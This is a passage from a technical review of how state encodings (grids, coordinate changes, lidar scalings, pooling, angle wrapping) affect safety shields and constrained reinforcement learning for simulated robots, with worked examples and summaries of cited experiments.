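The algorithm next rules out the cells in the corners of the grid. From (1, 1), the system moves to about (1.29, −0.57) and would continue safely around the origin at a radius of 1.41. But the cell it has entered also contains (1, −0.1), from which the system moves to (0.27, −0.97), in one of the central cells. The algorithm therefore treats (1, 1) as a state that might hit the obstacle, although no real path from (1, 1) does.

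Polar coordinates solve the problem by describing each state with its angle and radius. The motion changes only the angle, so a state never leaves its ring of cells, and the obstacle's edge is a line of constant radius. Once the algorithm marks the cells that touch the obstacle, it has no more cells to remove. If a grid line coincides with the obstacle's edge, the grid reproduces the boundary exactly. Otherwise, the safe states lost all lie within one ring.

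To compute a shield in new coordinates, the algorithm maps each new cell back to the original states, applies the original dynamics, and maps the results to the new coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way is also safe in the original coordinates. This holds even if the change of coordinates merges states, because the algorithm accounts for every original state that maps to the same new state. Merging adds transitions, however, which makes the shield stricter.

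They tested the method on three simulated systems:

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s to 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min to 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s to 0.24 s |

The satellite is an oscillator that can also move inwards or outwards. It has to avoid several round obstacles and stay within two units of the centre. The shield blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle on the original grid, but not in polar coordinates. The other obstacles still required fairly small cells, because each has a narrow tail of states behind it from which moving straight ahead leads to a collision.

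The ball has to keep bouncing, and the controller can hit it only when it is at least 4 m high. In free fall its height and speed change constantly, but its mechanical energy stays the same. A 1 kg ball with less than about 39 joules can never get back up to 4 m, so energy captures much of what matters for safety. Energy alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the ball is high enough to hit now. Energy and height together aren't enough either, because they determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. A shield on a grid of energy and height marks every cell as unsafe. Energy and velocity together determine the full state, and a grid of 650 cells is then enough.

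For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues didn't know of any quantity that stays constant, so they estimated the shape of the boundary. On a 20 × 20 grid in the original coordinates, the full algorithm left no safe cell. They therefore stopped it after three steps, before the errors built up, and fitted a cubic curve midway between the upper and lower boundaries. Measuring angular velocity relative to this curve flattened the boundaries, and a 20 × 20 grid then produced a usable shield.

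These reductions in cell count depend partly on judgement, because the team chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields looked similar. Neither shield in a pair was strictly more permissive than the other. The ball's thousandfold reduction also depends on the system having an almost ideal coordinate, while the cart-pole's cell count fell by only about half.

### Better shields but not better learning

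Brorholt and colleagues tested whether coordinates that make the boundary easier to represent also make learning easier. They trained agents in the original or transformed coordinates, with no shield, a shield from the original grid or a shield from the transformed grid. The table gives each agent's score over 1,000 episodes. Higher scores are better for the satellite and lower scores are better for the other two.

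| System | Coordinates for learning | No shield | Original shield | Transformed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Original | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Satellite | Transformed | 0.917 | 0.889 | 1.176 |
| Bouncing ball | Original | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Bouncing ball | Transformed | 39.128 | 40.024 | 39.099 |
| Cart-pole | Original | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Cart-pole | Transformed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

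The transformed shield had the best score or tied for it in every row. For the satellite, the original shield did worse than no shield, probably because it ruled out so many safe routes.

Learning in the transformed coordinates generally didn't help. Under the transformed shield, the satellite's score fell from 1.499 to 1.176 and the ball's cost rose from 36.6 to 39.1. Only the cart-pole agent did better, and it had almost no room to improve. The experiment trained one agent per combination, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

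Brorholt and colleagues don't explain this result. A plausible reason is that a shield only has to represent the safety boundary, while an agent also has to represent where the rewards are. The satellite collects rewards at random positions in the plane, and polar coordinates don't make those easier to find. Coordinates that suit the safety boundary may therefore be a poor input for the agent, and a designer can use different coordinates for each.

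### Storing the shield and sampling its transitions

Computing a shield may require a fine grid, but the result can be stored as fewer, larger regions. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes a shield and then merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. For the bouncing ball, it merged 1,430,000 cells into 2,972 rectangular regions. With energy as a coordinate, it needed only 1,300 cells, which it merged into 79 regions.

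Merging cells at this stage leaves the boundary unchanged, because the merged cells already had the same allowed actions. Using larger cells from the start can move the boundary, because the algorithm then computes transitions from those cells and errors accumulate faster. For the ball, a coarser grid gave a less permissive shield or left no safe cell.

The tool finds transitions by simulating a few states from each cell. For the ball, it used nine states per cell, with three values for each continuous variable. If these simulations miss a dangerous transition, the shield may allow an unsafe action. Brorholt and colleagues therefore tested each shield in 10,000 simulated runs and found no violations. For the ball, this puts the chance of an unsafe run below about 0.05%, with 99% confidence. By contrast, an unshielded agent that learned only to minimise hits let the ball stop in all 10,000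 runs.

Users can also leave variables out of the grid to reduce the number of cells. The tool then sets each omitted variable to its initial value in every simulation. This is harmless if the variable doesn't affect safety, as with a cost counter. If it does, each cell contains states that the simulations never visit, so the shield can be unsafe.

### The margin that grid spacing requires

Instead of examining whole cells, a designer can check safety at separate grid points and add a margin for the states in between. Suppose every state x is within a distance τ of some grid point xᵢ, and the margin function h has Lipschitz constant L. Then

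h(x) ≥ h(xᵢ) − Lτ

so a margin of at least Lτ at the grid point guarantees that every state within τ of it is safe. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, h is the distance minus 1 m, so L is 1. With grid points in the middle of the 0.4 m cells, τ is 0.2 m. The point at 1.0 m has no margin and fails the test, while the point at 1.4 m has a margin of 0.4 m and passes. The boundary again moves to 1.2 m.

Guaranteeing that a safe action exists takes a larger margin, because both the current state and the next one can differ from those at the grid point. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, derive it for a safety filter with a learned model of the dynamics. They use a safety index φ, which has the opposite sign to a margin function, so states with φ ≤ 0 are safe. Every state must have an action u that satisfies

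φ(f(x, u)) < max(φ(x) − η, 0)

where f(x, u) is the next state and η is a small positive number. In other words, the action must reduce the index when the system is unsafe and keep it below zero otherwise.

Suppose an action satisfies this condition at a grid point. If the system takes the same action from a state within τ, the next state differs by at most L_f τ, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The index on the left can therefore be higher by up to L_φ L_f τ, where L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the index. The limit on the right can be lower by up to L_φ τ. The action is certain to work at the nearby state if, at the grid point, it satisfies the condition with at least this much to spare:

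L_φ L_f τ + L_φ τ = L_φ(1 + L_f)τ

Zhao and colleagues add another term for errors in the learned model. This model is a Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so their guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

This margin can limit which grids are usable at all. Suppose the braking robot can also reverse, and it must keep a distance of at least k times its speed, so φ = kv − d. From 2 m/s, full braking for 0.1 seconds covers 0.19 m and reduces the speed by 0.2 m/s, which lowers φ by 0.2k − 0.19. L_f is 1.1 and, for k of at least 1, L_φ equals k. If we ignore η and model error, the condition becomes

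0.2k − 0.19 > 2.1kτ

With grid points 1 cm and 1 cm/s apart, τ is 0.01, so k must be at least about 1.06 and the robot must keep 2.1 m from the wall at 2 m/s. At 5 cm and 5 cm/s, k rises to 2 and the distance to 4 m. Above about 9.5 cm and 9.5 cm/s, no value of k works. Even with a perfect grid, the robot would have to keep 1.9 m away under this rule instead of the true 1 m, because the rule is linear in speed and the stopping distance is not.

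Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a simulated robot arm with two joints that had to avoid a wall. They started with a spacing of τ = 0.5 and reduced it until the condition held, at τ = 0.174 with 2,516 training samples. Their formula then gave k = 2.54, and every state they tested had a safe action. With k = 0.1, many states had none. Smaller spacing gave tighter bounds on the safety index but required more data.

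The tests on more complex robots used deep Gaussian processes, which handle more data but lose the guarantee. In those tests, the filter reduced violations to about 1% of an ordinary learning agent's. The tests compared the filter with other methods but did not compare different grid spacings.

### Interpolating between grid points

Interpolation estimates a value inside a cell as a weighted average of the values at the surrounding grid points. At 2 m/s, the braking robot has a margin of −0.2 m at a distance of 0.8 m and +0.2 m at 1.2 m. Interpolating between these two margins gives zero at 1.0 m, exactly where the boundary is.

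The result is exact because the margin changes linearly with distance, but the margin isn't linear in speed. If the grid has points at 0 and 2 m/s, interpolation gives a stopping distance of 0.5 m at 1 m/s, whereas the true value is 0.25 m. This error is on the safe side because the stopping distance curves upwards with speed. The error also shrinks with the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing cuts it to a quarter but would only halve the margin Lτ.

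Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, studied a simulated car turning left across traffic, using a grid spaced at 2 m for positions, 2 m/s for vehicle speeds and 1 m/s for pedestrian speeds. For each grid state and action, they computed the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision, and they interpolated these probabilities for states in between. The agent could choose only actions with a probability above 0.9999. If no action qualified, it fell back on a safe default.

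Interpolating probabilities may recover much less of the lost space than interpolating margins. In the braking example, the probability of avoiding a crash is 0 at 0.8 m and 1 at 1.2 m. The interpolated value at 1.1 m is 0.75, so a threshold of 0.9999 excludes that distance even though the robot can certainly stop from there. The boundary is again almost at 1.2 m. Interpolation can also miss a danger that lies between grid points, such as a thin post with safe positions on either side. Lipschitz margins avoid this problem because they bound how much worse any state between grid points can be.

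Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate for interpolation errors, but they don't calculate how much stricter. In 10,000 simulations, their agent had no collisions in any of three traffic scenarios, while an unrestricted agent crashed in 0.2% to 0.96% of runs. Even an agent that chose randomly among the allowed actions never crashed. These results support the method as a whole, but Bouton and colleagues didn't compare it with the same grid without interpolation. Zero crashes in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, which is higher than the 0.01% that the threshold was meant to guarantee.

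### When a constraint has to fit the cells

Some methods avoid the problem of mixed cells by assuming that there are none. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer an unknown constraint from examples of good behaviour. If an expert takes a detour when a more efficient path is available, the more efficient path probably violates a constraint. Their algorithm labels each cell as safe or unsafe so that every demonstrated path contains only safe cells and every more efficient alternative contains at least one unsafe cell.

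The cells of a 5 × 5 grid can be labelled safe or unsafe in about 34 million ways. Four demonstrations alone left 256 of these labellings, and adding the lower-cost paths left three. A cell that is unsafe in all the remaining labellings must be unsafe, provided that no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. The paper's main theorem, that the recovered region lies inside the true unsafe region, depends on this assumption.

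Real obstacles rarely line up with a grid. If the edge of a shelf runs through the middle of a cell and a demonstrated path passes through the free half, the algorithm must label the whole cell safe, including the half that contains the shelf. A worst-case shield would label the same cell unsafe. If a path that scores better on the task objective hits the shelf in that cell, and all of its other cells are also known to be safe, no consistent labelling exists. Chou and colleagues also describe a version that gives cells probabilities of being unsafe, but it isn't guaranteed to be cautious.

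### Where discrete codes help

Dividing observations into cells can also make learning easier, although the experiments showing this measured reward or prediction accuracy, not constraint violations. Tile coding, a long-established method, lays several offset grids over the same observations and gives the agent one active cell from each. With four grids of 0.4 m cells, each shifted 0.1 m from the last, the braking robot can distinguish distances 0.1 m apart while still applying what it learns at one distance to others in the same cell. One of the grids has an edge at 1.0 m, so a simple learner could place the boundary there.

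In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) compared learned discrete codes with continuous latents in small grid worlds. They trained world models on a million random transitions and tested how well the models reproduced the distribution of states over 30 steps. Models with discrete codes were better at predicting rare events, such as picking up a key or passing through a door. This advantage appeared only when the world model was small. With enough capacity, all the methods performed about equally well.

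Meyer and colleagues attribute the benefit to the use of sparse binary vectors, in which most entries are zero, rather than to discrete values as such. They also found that agents with sparse or discrete codes adapted faster when their environment changed. Because crashes are rare, a small world model might learn them better from such codes, but Meyer and colleagues didn't test this.

Dividing observations into cells can also reduce the effect of small errors. In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) replaced each input value with the nearest of a small set of learned values, usually 8 or 16. They then disturbed the inputs of simulated robots, either randomly or in ways designed to cause the most harm. Across five tasks, the replacement raised the average score for maintaining reward under these disturbances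 from about 63 to 74 out of 100. Evenly spaced values scored about 69, so learning the values helped. With too few values, the agents performed worse even without disturbances.

This protection is weakest at the edges of cells. Luu and colleagues point out that an input near an edge can still switch to the neighbouring value. Suppose a braking robot coasts at 2 m/s until its reading falls below 1.2 m. At a true distance of 1.1 m, a 5 cm error makes no difference. But at 1.19 m, a reading 2 cm too high falls in the next cell, so the robot coasts for another 0.1 seconds. By its next decision it is 0.99 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time.

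## What do hand-designed distance sensors tell the agent about obstacles?

Many hand-designed distance sensors divide the directions around a robot into cells, as a grid does, but leave distance continuous. The agent learns roughly where the nearest obstacle is, but much less about its size, what lies behind it, or whether the robot could fit past it. The designer also chooses how to scale the distances, which can make the safety boundary easier or harder to learn without adding or removing information.

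### How the pseudo-lidar works

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI built for reinforcement learning with constraints, and Safety-Gymnasium is its successor. The default sensor in these tasks, called pseudo-lidar, computes its readings from the object positions stored in the simulator instead of sending out laser beams. It divides the circle around the robot into 16 bins of 22.5° and records one number for each.

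The lidar has a separate set of bins for each type of object. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, an agent in the constrained versions of that task receives 48 lidar readings between 0 and 1, with 16 each for the goal, hazards (circles on the floor that the robot must not enter) and vases (fragile blocks).

The calculation appears in full in a modified copy of Safety Gym that zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published with a safe learning algorithm. For each object, the code finds the distance D from the robot's position to the object's centre, and the bin that contains the object's direction. It then converts D into a reading s in one of two ways:

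s = max(0, R − D)/R (linear, with range R)

s = e^(−αD) (exponential, with decay factor α)

If several objects fall in one bin, the bin keeps the largest reading, which belongs to the nearest object. A bin with no objects stays at 0.

Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* gives a different linear formula, D/R, which rises with distance. This is almost certainly a documentation error. Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* describes a sensor that reads 0.1 for an object at 90% of the range and 0.9 for one at 10%, which matches the code above. Readings also fall with distance in the version of the sensor that OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe learning algorithms, implements for Safety-Gymnasium. The rising formula would not work with the rest of the design, because each bin keeps its largest reading and a far object would therefore hide a near one. An object touching the robot would also give a reading of 0,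 the same as an empty bin.

### What happens at the edge of a bin

The readings would jump when an object crosses from one bin to the next, so an option called aliasing, which is on by default, smooths them by spreading each reading into the neighbouring bins. If a is the object's position within its bin, from 0 at the edge shared with the previous bin to 1 at the edge shared with the next, then the object's own bin still receives the full reading s, the next bin receives a·s, and the previous bin receives (1 − a)·s.

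The table shows the readings for a hazard 0.9 m away, so s = 0.7, as it crosses the bin edge at 45°.

| Hazard's direction | 0–22.5° | 22.5–45° | 45–67.5° | 67.5–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44°, no aliasing | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 46°, no aliasing | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 44°, with aliasing | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 46°, with aliasing | 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Without aliasing, two readings change by 0.70 at the edge, however small the movement. With aliasing, the readings in both middle bins approach 0.70 as the object nears the edge from either side, and those in the outer two approach 0. The same holds with several objects, because the largest of several continuous readings is itself continuous. The readings then jump only when the robot passes exactly over an object's centre and the object's direction flips.

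Aliasing also lets the agent work out the exact direction of a single object from the ratio between the readings in two neighbouring bins. Without aliasing, the agent knows only which 22.5° bin the object is in.

The readings are far more sensitive to a hazard's direction than to its distance, even though distance determines whether the robot is violating the constraint. In the goal tasks, a hazard has a radius of 0.2 m. At its edge, moving 1 cm towards the centre raises the linear reading by 0.003, while moving 1 cm sideways changes each neighbouring bin by about 0.12.

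### What the readings leave out

The sensors measure the distance to each object's centre, so the readings contain no information about its size. In the goal tasks, the cost begins 0.2 m from a hazard's centre, where the linear reading is 0.93. If the hazards grew to a radius of 0.3 m, the cost would begin at a reading of 0.90, but the observation wouldn't show the change. The agent can learn the radius from the costs it incurs, but only for hazards of the size it trained on. Hao's robot arm learned to avoid pillars it couldn't observe in the same way.

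An agent also can't always tell whether there is a gap between two hazards. Suppose two hazards are 2.5 m away in the same bin, one near each edge, with a = 0.1 and a = 0.9. The robot can drive through the gap of about 38 cm between them, because the cost depends only on the position of its centre. The bin reads 0.17 and its two neighbours each read 0.15. If a third hazard fills the gap at the same distance, the readings stay the same, so the agent can't tell from this observation alone whether the route is open or blocked. As the robot approaches, the hazards spread into different bins and the readings for the two cases start to differ.

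The sensor's range also limits safe speed. With linear scaling, objects more than 3 m away read 0, as if they didn't exist, so a hazard's edge is at most 2.8 m away when its reading first rises above 0. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can't stop in that distance if it is travelling faster than about 3.3 m/s, so no policy could make higher speeds safe among hazards it has not yet detected.

Safety Gym also provides the robot's own velocity, which gives the agent the speed information it needs for stationary objects. Some tasks include moving obstacles, called gremlins. The lidar gives only their current positions, so the agent needs a history of readings to work out where they are heading.

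Designers sometimes hide objects deliberately. In tasks where the robot must press the right button and avoid the others, all the button readings drop to 0 for ten steps after a correct press. Touching a wrong button adds nothing to the cost signal during this time. In zifanwu's copy of the code, the readings return one step before the cost does. The next target is random, so the button the robot has just pressed may now be a wrong one, and a robot still touching it may have only one step to react. In these tasks, a zero can mean either that no button is nearby or that the button readings are temporarily turned off.

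### What natural lidar reads when it detects nothing

Both benchmarks also offer "natural" lidar, which traces rays through the simulated scene. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, each ray returns the distance to the object it hits, or −1 if it hits nothing. A distance of 0 means touching, so the value for no object is next to the most dangerous reading. If an object 2 m away moves out of a ray's path, the reading drops from 2 to −1.

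Passing these values to the agent unchanged makes the boundary harder to represent. If distances below 1 m are unsafe, the safe readings are −1 and everything above 1, with the unsafe ones in between, so no single threshold separates safe from unsafe. A neural network can represent two thresholds, but it has to learn to raise its estimate of danger as the reading falls towards 0 and lower it again at −1.

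Safety Gym's original code avoids the problem. In *engine.py*, which defines its sensors, a ray that hits an object at distance D returns e^(−D), and a ray that hits nothing returns 0. Empty space therefore gives nearly the same reading as a distant object, as in the pseudo-lidar.

Safety-Gymnasium's documentation warns that natural lidar is "significantly more difficult" but gives no measurements or explanation. The −1 may contribute, but so may the gaps between rays, where an object can go undetected. Pseudo-lidar can't miss an object this way. With 16 rays spaced 22.5° apart, a vase 20 cm wide can fit between two of them once its centre is more than about 0.73 m away. When the robot moves closer and a ray hits the vase, the reading jumps from "nothing" to a distance well under a metre.

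Hazards may be even harder to detect. In *engine.py*, they are flat discs whose tops are 3 cm above the floor, so a sensor that casts level rays from above that height would miss them. A robot with such a sensor would have to learn about hazards entirely from the cost signal.

### Comparing distance scalings by slope

The slope of a scaling is how much the reading changes per metre. Over a range of 3 m, linear scaling has a slope of 1/3 everywhere. Exponential scaling with a decay factor of 1 has a slope of e^(−D) at distance D, which is steeper than linear scaling only where D is below ln 3, or about 1.1 m. The table adds a logarithmic scaling, chosen so that it gives a reading of 1 at 0 m, and a reciprocal scaling, chosen so that it gives a reading of 1 at 0.2 m.

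| Scaling | Reading | Slope at 0.3 m | Slope at 1 m | Slope at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − D/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponential | e^(−D) | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Logarithmic | 1 − ln(1 + D)/ln 4 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Reciprocal | 0.2/D | 2.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The scaling that makes the boundary clearest depends on speed, because a faster robot's boundary is farther from the obstacle. Scalings that emphasise short distances suit slow robots. For the braking robot at 1 m/s, the boundary is 0.25 m from the wall, where the reciprocal reading changes nearly ten times as fast with distance as the linear one. At 2 m/s the boundary is at 1 m, where the reciprocal reading changes more slowly than the linear one. At 3 m/s it is at 2.25 m, where the exponential reading changes less than a third as fast as the linear one.

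A steeper slope in the encoding can help with errors that arise after the encoding, such as those caused by a network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs. It doesn't correct sensor errors. If the sensor overestimates a distance by 2 cm, the steeper slope magnifies this error by the same factor as a real change of 2 cm.

The observation and the reward can scale distance differently. In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to control a simulated vessel with rangefinders that reached 150 m. They gave the agent a linear closeness, 1 − D/150, but penalised it in proportion to 1/D². When an obstacle moves from 10 m to 5 m away, the closeness rises by only 0.03, while the penalty for that ray quadruples. The agent's value network has to learn this steep increase from a small change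 in its input. A logarithmic closeness over the same range, 1 − ln(1 + D)/ln 151, would change faster than the linear one when the obstacle is within about 29 m.

### Does the scaling change what agents learn?

In *IPAPRec*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared robots trained on the same lidar data with different scalings. They argue that ordinary readings cause two problems. First, a gap the robot can fit through can be only a few centimetres wider than one it can't, so the readings for the two are almost identical. Second, long distances take up most of the sensor's range although they matter little for avoiding obstacles, so an agent trained in crowded rooms receives unfamiliar inputs in open ones.

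To quantify this, Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of the encoded range that represents short distances. For a scaling P that always rises or always falls, this share is

|P(T) − P(m)| / |P(M) − P(m)|

where m and M are the shortest and longest possible readings and T is the longest distance that counts as short. Take m = 0.2 m, M = 30 m and T = 1 m. Distances up to 1 m then occupy only 2.7% of the range on a linear scale, but 81% with the reciprocal 1/D. Zhang and colleagues prove that any scaling that is steepest at short distances and gradually flattens gives them a larger share than a linear one.

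The IPAPRec method replaces each distance D with 1/(D − β). The agent learns β together with its policy, and β must stay below the shortest possible reading. As β approaches that limit, the scaling emphasises short distances more strongly. A normalised version also keeps the scaled readings between 0 and 1.

The experiments compared four scalings using four combinations of network, robot and training room, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s throughout. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed in three unfamiliar scenes: an empty room, an office and a crowded room. Each figure averages five training runs and uses the best success rate reached during training, which overstates the performance of all the methods.

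| Network | Lidar range | Raw distance | Distance divided by range | IPAPRec | Normalised IPAPRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fully connected | 30 m | 58.8 | 36.5 | 88.7 | 83.5 |
| Second fully connected | 5.6 m | 71.3 | 70.3 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Convolutional | 5.6 m | 42.5 | 65.9 | 75.1 | 91.6 |
| Fully connected with dropout | 30 m | 76.3 | 37.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

Both reciprocal versions beat both ordinary scalings in every row. They also did better in the training rooms, where each averaged 94% success, against 75% for raw distances and 64% for distances divided by the range. In the first combination, Zhang and colleagues also tried exponential and logarithmic scalings with learned parameters. Both beat the ordinary scalings, but neither did as well as the reciprocal.

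Dividing by the range only changes the unit, so short distances keep the same share. Yet dividing by a range of 30 m worked much worse than leaving the distances in metres, while dividing by a range of 5.6 m worked about equally well in one case and better in the other. The share of short distances therefore can't be the whole explanation. Another plausible cause is that, after dividing by 30, the input changes by only 0.03 per metre, which is too little for the network to pick up easily.

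These are among the clearest results on how an encoding affects navigation, because the sensor and the task stay the same while the scaling changes. However, they measure success rather than safety, since an episode fails if the robot crashes or runs out of time. In the empty room, agents trained on raw distances took long detours and sometimes circled the target, so some of the improvement has little to do with obstacles.

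Zhang and colleagues placed a robot in front of two similar gates, one wide enough to pass through and one too narrow. The agent trained on raw distances drove through the wide gate but also tried the narrow one and crashed. The IPAPRec agent drove through the wide gate and went around the narrow one.

Tests on a real robot showed a similar pattern. The agent trained on raw distances crashed once on a crowded indoor course. Outdoors, it covered 180 m without reaching any of its seven targets, a failure that again reflects wandering more than collisions. The IPAPRec agent completed every task in all three locations and needed only 45 m to reach all seven outdoor targets.

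### Reducing many rays to a few sectors

A lidar may produce hundreds of readings, and designers often combine neighbouring ones to keep the network's input small. Zhang and colleagues reduced 1,080 rays to 36 or 30 values for some of their networks by keeping the shortest distance in each group. Meyer and colleagues divided 225 rays, spanning 240°, into 25 sectors of nine rays and considered three ways to reduce each sector to one distance.

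Min pooling keeps the shortest distance in each sector. This is cautious, but it can make open routes look blocked, because it effectively widens each obstacle to the edges of every sector it touches. A gap stays visible only if it contains at least one whole sector. At 60 m, a sector is about 10 m wide, so a 9 m gap between two obstacles would look closed even though the vessel is 4 m wide.

Max pooling keeps the longest distance, which causes the opposite error. If eight of the nine rays hit an obstacle 10 m ahead and the ninth hits nothing, the sector reads 150 m. An obstacle about 1.5 m wide is then missing from the observation, even though the vessel would reach it in five seconds at its top speed of 2 m/s.

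Meyer and colleagues therefore proposed feasibility pooling, which estimates how far the vessel could travel within the sector. The algorithm goes through the sector's distances from shortest to longest. At each distance x, it finds neighbouring rays that reach beyond x and uses the angle between rays to estimate the width of the opening. If the opening is wider than the vessel, the algorithm goes on to the next distance. Otherwise, it returns x.

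This reading also jumps, but often at a useful point. Suppose two obstacles 60 m away leave a gap inside one sector, with nothing behind them. While the gap is too narrow for the vessel, the sector reads 60 m. Once the gap is wide enough, the reading jumps to 150 m and the closeness falls from 0.6 to 0. This jump happens when the vessel can fit through the gap, unlike the jump at a bin edge without aliasing, which depends only on where the designer drew the edge.

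The match is only approximate, because the algorithm estimates the gap from separate rays. Neighbouring rays are 1.07° apart, or 1.1 m at a distance of 60 m. Four free rays there count as a 4.5 m opening, but the true gap could be between 3.4 and 5.6 m, so the sector may look passable when it is not. The estimate improves as the vessel approaches. The test also leaves no room for steering errors, since any opening wider than 4 m counts as passable.

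Feasibility pooling also produces jumps at sector edges, because it examines each sector separately. For example, if a 6 m gap 40 m away is centred on the edge between two sectors, each sector contains only half of it. Half the gap is too narrow for the vessel, so both sectors read 40 m and the passage looks closed. If the vessel turns by about two degrees, enough of the gap falls within one sector for that reading to jump to 150 m, although the gap hasn't changed. Closer than about 24 m, an entire sector is narrower than the vessel, so any obstacle blocks its whole sector and feasibility pooling gives the same result as min pooling.

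No form of pooling can recover an obstacle that lies between the rays. With this sensor, an object 1 m wide can be missed beyond about 53 m, and one 2.8 m wide only near the maximum range. The vessel would take more than 25 seconds to cover 53 m, so it would normally detect the smaller object in time. The simulation didn't test whether it would, because the circular obstacles had an average radius of 30 m.

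Meyer and colleagues compared the three pooling methods' computing time and response to sensor noise, but reported training a policy only with feasibility pooling. This method was slower than the other two, although the difference was negligible next to the time needed to simulate the rays. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 to 30 m to the distances, the output of feasibility pooling changed slightly less than the outputs of the other two. These comparisons do not show whether min pooling would have made the vessel too cautious or max pooling would have caused more collisions.

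The trained policy reached its goal in 84% to 100% of episodes, depending on how the reward weighted obstacle avoidance against staying on the planned path. The agent received this weight as an input. At the most cautious settings, it succeeded in all 100 test episodes, but its average distance from the path rose from about 22 m to as much as 81 m. The sensor and the pooling stayed the same throughout, so changing the reward alone can move the learned boundary a long way.

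Zhang and colleagues provide limited evidence that pooling can help. They trained convolutional networks on either all 512 rays of a lidar or 128 values min-pooled from those rays. The best results came from 128 values with normalised IPAPRec. However, each value covered only about 1.9°, so the finding may not hold for the much wider sectors on the vessel.

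## What goes wrong where the encoding jumps?

Where the encoding jumps, an agent's behaviour can change abruptly even though nothing important in the world has changed. Lidar readings without aliasing jump at every bin edge, and feasibility pooling produces a jump when a gap becomes wide enough for the vessel. The harm a jump does depends largely on where it lies relative to the safety boundary.

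### How a jump reaches the action

The agent's action is π(E(s)), the policy π applied to the encoding E(s) of the state s. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π and the encoding jumps by J, two almost identical states on either side of the jump can receive actions that differ by up to

L_π · J

This is only an upper limit. A policy can respond the same way on both sides, but it has to learn this because the two inputs are far apart. The cost critic has the same problem, since a crash on one side of the jump has little effect on its estimate for the other.

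An encoding that jumps at the safety boundary can make the boundary easier to learn. At 2 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, the braking robot can coast for one more interval at a distance of 1.2 m but must brake at any shorter distance. A policy that receives only distance and speed needs a slope of 200 m/s² per metre to switch from coasting to braking at 2 m/s² within 1 cm. If the input also includes a flag that switches from 0 to 1 at 1.2 m, a slope of 2 m/s² per unit of the flag is enough, and neural networks generally learn gentle slopes more easily than steep ones.

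A flag that switches near the safety boundary, but not exactly at it, can mislead the agent. Suppose the flag switches at 1.05 m, and the robot learns to brake when it comes on. The robot covers 0.2 m between decisions, so it may start braking anywhere between 1.05 m and 0.85 m, but it needs 1 m to stop. If those positions are equally likely, three quarters of the approaches end in a crash. The distance reading has all the information the robot needs to brake in time, but the robot may rely on the flag because it is a simpler cue and almost right. A flag at 3 m would be less dangerous, but it would still split similar safe states into two groups and leave each group with less data.

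There seems to be no experiment that adds or removes a jump while keeping everything else fixed, then counts constraint violations. The size of a jump can be calculated, and the limit L_π · J follows from the definition of the Lipschitz constant, but the claim that jumps make trained agents violate constraints is an inference from experiments on learning speed, results in control theory and attacks on safe agents.

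### Headings and rotations

A heading angle usually runs from −π to π. Headings of π − 0.01 and −π + 0.01 are 0.02 radians apart, or about one degree, but their numerical values differ by about 6.26. The usual remedy, described in *Modeling Human Motion with Quaternion-based Neural Networks* (2019), is to replace the angle θ with the pair (cos θ, sin θ). The distance between two such pairs is 2 sin(Δ/2), where Δ is the true angle between the headings, so the pairs for these two headings are about 0.02 apart.

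The wrap matters for safety if it falls among dangerous headings. Suppose east is heading 0, a wall lies to the west, and a robot near the wall must not drive within 0.3 radians of due west. In the raw angle, the forbidden headings form two separate ranges, one above 2.84 and one below −2.84. In the pair, they form a single range where cos θ is below −0.955. If the robot has always approached the wall by turning from the north, its critic has data only from the range above 2.84 and may underestimate the danger at −3.0. If the wall were to the east, the forbidden headings would form a single range around 0 in the raw angle, although the task would be physically the same.

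An encoding can jump at a point where the policy has to switch abruptly anyway. In *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019) give a simulated aircraft the angle to its destination as a number between −π and π. The angle jumps when the destination is directly behind the aircraft, which is also where the aircraft has to choose between turning left and right.

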